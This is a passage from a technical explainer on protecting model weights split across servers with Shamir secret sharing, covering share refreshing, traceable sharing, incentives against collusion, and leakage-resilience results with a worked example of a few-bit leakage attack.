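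For a network with 100 million weights, five servers and four-byte shares, each server sends 1.6 gigabytes per refresh. Making the sharings of zero in batches, as with the masks, reduces this to about 0.5 gigabytes. Each refresh needs new randomness, because an intruder who copied an old seed could predict the change. If servers may cheat, the others also have to check that each polynomial equals 0 at zero, because otherwise one server could alter the weights.

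The weakest step is the last, because a single forgotten backup keeps an old share alive.

### Tracing a leaked share

Refreshing also does nothing against t operators who agree to pool their current shares. Cryptographers have therefore looked for ways to make collusion risky.

Suppose server 3 sells its share of the weight 3, and the buyer builds a program, called a reconstruction box, that reveals the weight when someone supplies one more share. *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* (Hoffmann) attributes this model to Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024). If the owner obtains the box, the owner can enter server 1's share, 13, and get 3, then enter 14 and get 55. The difference, 52, is 3/2 modulo 101, which is server 1's interpolation multiplier when the other share comes from server 3. If server 2 had sold its share, the difference would have been 2, so the owner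 can tell which server sold its share.

The owner now knows who leaked the share but cannot prove it, because the owner dealt all the shares and could have built the box itself. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) addresses this problem. In its scenario, a collector offers each server $100 for a processed version of its share and promises that nothing in it will identify the seller. The scheme needs t ≥ 4. The owner and each server jointly compute that server's share, so the owner does not know all of it. A tracing algorithm takes the box and the shares it received and produces evidence for a judge. Even an owner who colludes with all the other servers has only a negligible probability of framing an honest one.

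The scheme also extends to servers that compute on a client's data. These servers could sell their shares of intermediate values, so those shares must be traceable too. But the guaranteed chance of catching a seller shrinks as the computation grows. With seven servers and t = 4, the formula for stored secrets gives about 70% for a box that always works, up to a constant factor. For the roughly 138,000 multiplications in Liu and colleagues' smallest network, the corresponding formula gives less than one in 75,000. This is only a lower bound, so the actual chance may be higher, but such a small guarantee does little to reassure a model owner.

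Tracing also depends on what the box does. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that it is easy to build boxes that defeat the guarantees of all earlier schemes, and it provides stronger guarantees. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves that tracing is impossible in a general model where the box can store earlier queries. Tracing also does not help against t operators who use the stolen model only in private, because they never produce a box.

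### Paying colluders to betray each other

Colluders can avoid showing each other their shares by running a secure computation among themselves that outputs only the secret. Dziembowski and colleagues designed *secret sharing with snitching* so that even this kind of collusion leaves evidence. Reconstructing the secret requires a huge number of hash computations, which one machine can do quickly but a group inside a secure computation cannot. One colluder therefore has to compute the hashes on its own machine, and its record of them can serve as proof against another colluder.

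The servers first pay deposits into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that checks accusations of collusion. The owner then deals the shares. If a colluder submits a valid proof before the agreed date, the contract confiscates the accused server's deposit and can pay part of it to the informer. Honest servers cannot lose their deposits through a false accusation, except with negligible probability. The scheme does not help if one company controls t servers, because there is no separate colluder who could report it.

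Dealing the shares is slow because the honest parties must jointly compute n²κ hashes, where n is the number of servers and κ is the security parameter. With κ = 128, that is 3,200 hashes for five servers and about 56,000 for 21. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) removed this step and also covered colluders who use a trusted third party.

The more serious problem for inference is that the scheme treats any joint computation on the shares as an attack, and private inference is such a computation. An owner could use snitching to protect the key to an encrypted backup of the model, but not the shares that the servers use to answer queries.

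*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues) makes no assumption about how the servers collude. In its simplest mechanism, the first server to prove that it knows something about the secret gets a reward, and all the others pay a penalty. Each colluder therefore has to fear that another will report first. Innocent servers also pay the penalty, because any t servers in a t-out-of-n scheme could be the colluders.

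Their second mechanism avoids this by allowing only certain groups to reconstruct the secret. With seven servers, for example, seven groups of three can be chosen so that any two servers belong to exactly one group. If two colluders inform, the third can then be identified. However, three missing servers can block reconstruction, compared with five in an ordinary 3-out-of-7 scheme. The neural-network protocols would also need redesigning, since they only work if any sufficiently large group can interpolate.

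### A few bits from every server

The privacy proof covers an attacker who obtains whole shares from at most t−1 servers, but not one who learns a little about every share, perhaps from the servers' timing or power consumption.

Some secret-sharing systems use fields with 2^m elements, where addition works bit by bit without carrying. Any bit of the secret is then the sum, modulo 2, of one suitably chosen bit from each of t shares, so leaking those t bits reveals it. With some parameters, one bit from each of many shares reveals the entire secret.

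In prime fields, carrying mixes the bits, which makes such attacks harder. A scheme is resilient to one-bit leakage if, for any two secrets and any choice of one yes-or-no question per share, the answers have almost the same distribution. In 2018, Benhamouda, Degwekar, Ishai and Rabin proved that Shamir's scheme is resilient in this sense when t is at least 0.907n and n is large. By 2025, others had lowered the bound to 0.668n.

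None of this helped private inference, because multiplication requires n ≥ 2t−1, which keeps t close to n/2 or below. In October, Nguyen (2026) proved resilience for thresholds down to slightly below n/2 in *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing*. Sun and Wootters (2026) independently reached the same kind of result in *Improved Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing*. A month later, Zhang, Wang and Kong (2026) lowered the bound to 0.489n in *An Explicit Below Half Threshold Bound for the Local Leakage Resilience*.

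These theorems hold only for sufficiently large n, so they give no definite guarantee for five or 21 servers. They also allow for only a little ordinary collusion in addition to the leaks. An attacker with c complete shares and one bit from each of the rest effectively faces a scheme with n−c servers and threshold t−c. If t = n/2, the ratio (t−c)/(n−c) drops below 0.489 once c exceeds about 2% of the servers. An owner therefore cannot assume that a system withstands t−1 colluders combined with a small leak from every other server.

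With a few more bits per share, the attacker wins. Boudgoust and Simkin (2026), in *Scale, Round, Break*, need only log₂t bits plus a small constant from each share. Suppose that an attacker knows that the weight in the example is either 3 or −2, and that servers 1 and 2 hold the shares 13 and 23:

1. It multiplies the shares by their interpolation multipliers, 2 and −1, and by 10. The results are 58 and 73 modulo 101, and they add up to ten times the weight.
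2. It divides the field into four equal parts, numbered 0 to 3, and learns only which part each result falls in. Both fall in part 2, so each server leaks two bits.
3. It adds the part numbers and gets 4, which is 0 modulo 4. Rounding can make this sum at most one too low, so ten times the weight lies in part 0 or 1.

Ten times 3 is 30, which lies in part 1, while ten times −2 is −20, which wraps around to 81 and lies in part 3. The weight must therefore be 3. The factor of 10 moves the two candidates far apart, so a larger prime does not prevent the attack. A higher threshold adds more rounding errors, but the attacker needs only about two more bits per share when t rises from 3 to 11.

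The attacker has to choose what each server leaks, which an eavesdropper with a power meter usually cannot do. Nguyen proves that almost all leakage functions are harmless for large n, even if they reveal a constant fraction of each share's bits and t is a small fraction of n. A more realistic source of chosen bits is malware that can compute on a share but send out only a little data unnoticed. Over months, such malware could send out a weight's whole share bit by bit. Refreshing the shares often limits this, because bits from an old share do not help to complete a new one.
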